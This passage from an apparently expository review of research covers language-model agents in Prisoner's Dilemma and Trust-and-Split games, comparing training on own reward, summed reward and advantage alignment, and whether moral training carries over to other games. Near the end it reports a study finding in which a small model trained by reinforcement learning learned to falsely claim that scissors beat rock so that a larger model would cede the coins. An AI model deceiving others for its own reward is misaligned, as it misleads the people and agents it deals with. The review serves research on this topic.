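| Reputation, partner only | 32% | – |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Contracts are especially useful for telling the explanations apart, because a payment from one player to the other doesn't change the total. The Prisoner's Dilemma in this experiment has R = 2, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 1. Suppose the players agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2. A lone defector then gets 1 and its partner gets 2, so cooperating is better for each player whatever the other does. The totals are still 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does.

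An agent maximising the total payoff would have cooperated without the contract. The recent models defected without it and usually did well with it, as agents pursuing their own payoff would. Their written reasons are consistent with this. GPT-5.2, one of the six tested models, sorted these reasons into 15 categories, and the most common were maximising one's own payoff and playing an equilibrium strategy. But the prompt had told the models to maximise their own points, so these results show that they can follow that instruction, but not what they would pursue without it. A model's written reasons also may not be what determined its choice.

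When players changed partners, a lower chance of another round was associated with more cooperation. This fits self-interest less well, because a selfish player has less to gain from a good reputation when another round is less likely. When players kept the same partner, changing that chance between 70% and 90% made little difference. Self-interest doesn't predict much change in that range, because against a partner that never cooperates again after a defection, cooperating in this Prisoner's Dilemma earns a higher expected total payoff than defecting whenever the chance of another round is above 50%.

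Full cooperation also has the highest total in all four games, though in the trust game it is tied. Once the first player has invested, the two players have 20 points between them whether the second shares or keeps everything. Sharing doesn't raise the total, so a model that returns half is following something else, such as a norm of fairness or an incentive from the mechanism.

### Training on one's own reward or on the sum

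In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train small open models while the models played against each other. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, the researchers removed the game's name and called the actions A and B. All the models initially earned more than constant defection would give, but they drifted towards defecting when each was trained on its own reward.

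The most informative of the three games is Trust-and-Split, in which two players divide ten coins. Each receives a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. Each player sends the other one message and then requests a number of coins. If the requests total more than ten, the players get coins in proportion to their requests.

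The total is highest, at 100, when the player with the winning hand gets all the coins. Each player wins half the time, so both average 50 a round. If both always ask for everything, each gets five coins, for a total of 55 and an average of 27.5 each. Sharing the coins equally out of fairness gives the same result, so an agent that followed this familiar rule would miss almost half of the available total.

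Piche and colleagues trained one group of agents on their own rewards, another on the sum of both players' rewards, and a third by advantage alignment, a method that takes account of how the partner will respond. When they paired the agents, the average payoffs per round were:

| First agent's training | Second agent's training | First agent gets | Second agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
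| Sum | Sum | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Sum | Own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage alignment | Advantage alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage alignment | Own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage alignment | Sum | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The agents trained on the sum of payoffs scored less than a point below the maximum. They must have learned to give the coins to whoever valued them more, since neither greed nor equal sharing would have earned more than 27.5 points. This is good evidence that language models can learn to pursue the sum of payoffs when their reward includes it.

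Training agents on the sum also made them easy to exploit. An agent trained this way gives up all the coins when it has the losing hand. When it has the winning hand, a greedy partner still asks for everything and gets half. If the agent followed this rule strictly, it would average 25 and its partner 52.5, and in practice it did even worse. The pair's total also fell from about 100 to 68, so training only one player to pursue the sum did not produce a high sum.

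The agents trained on their own reward did not do very well for themselves either. Two of them got 27.5 each in a repeated game where each could have got nearly 50. They learned to take more coins in each round, but they did not learn to give way to each other.

Advantage alignment addresses this problem by adding a term to the agent's usual update. The term multiplies the partner's current advantage by the agent's own recent advantages, where an action's advantage is how much better it turns out than expected. When the agent has been doing well, training strengthens actions that help the partner, and when it has been doing badly, training weakens them. The agent thus learns to reward good treatment and punish bad treatment. The method needs information about the partner's rewards only during training.

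These agents earned less with each other than the agents trained on the sum did, but a greedy partner gained only a small advantage over them. They also took some advantage of partners that always cooperated. They therefore cooperate only conditionally, and a high total between two of them doesn't mean that either would give up some of its own payoff to raise the sum. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, which lowered the average.

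Piche and colleagues also trained a small model against a much larger one, GPT-OSS-120B, which they did not train and which used little reasoning. The small model learned to claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins. The larger model accepted this and earned less as a result. When the researchers trained the small model against a fixed advantage-alignment agent, it learned to cooperate, because that agent punished greed enough to make it unprofitable. The small model pursued its own reward in both cases, and only its partner differed.

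### Does moral training carry over to other games?

A model trained on the sum of both players' payoffs in one game might have learned to look for the highest total, or only that the action called cooperation earns a reward. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) provide a way to tell which in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*. They extended their earlier work on moral rewards for Q-learners to Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, and had it play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against tit-for-tat. One version's reward was that sum. Another lost 3 points whenever it defected against a partner that had just cooperated.

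Both versions learned to cooperate in training. The researchers then tested them on four other games against a partner that moved at random. In one of these games, Defective Coordination, reaching the highest total payoff requires defection. The version trained on the sum of payoffs still cooperated almost all the time, regardless of the payoffs or its partner's last move.

In the training game, always cooperating earned the same reward as pursuing the highest total, so the training didn't favour the second over the first. Tennant and colleagues suggest this explanation, and add that the model may have been unable to take its partner's previous move into account. Gemma 2 2B is also very small by current standards, and a more capable model might do better after the same training.

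The rule against betraying a cooperator carried over to new games much better than following the total did. In all the games, the model trained on this rule mostly defected after its partner defected, but almost never after its partner cooperated. The rule refers only to the partner's last move, so the model could follow it in a new game without reading the payoffs, whereas following the total requires comparing them.

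*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the test games are too similar to the training game to establish general moral behaviour. This is a fair criticism of the successful results, but the similarity also makes the failure in Defective Coordination more informative, since the model didn't adapt even to a closely related game. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) instead trains GPT-4o to imitate the choices that are optimal under a selfish or a moral utility function. Its training examples also come from a single game, a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves first, so the model could again learn the moves without learning the principle behind them.

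The names of the actions also mattered. During training, "action1" meant cooperating and "action2" meant defecting. The main tests used "action3" and "action4" to check that the model had not just memorised the labels, but the lower number still meant cooperating. When Tennant and colleagues kept the original labels and swapped their meanings, the model's behaviour changed, even though the game and its total payoffs stayed the same. They concluded that the model could not reason about the two labels in reverse.
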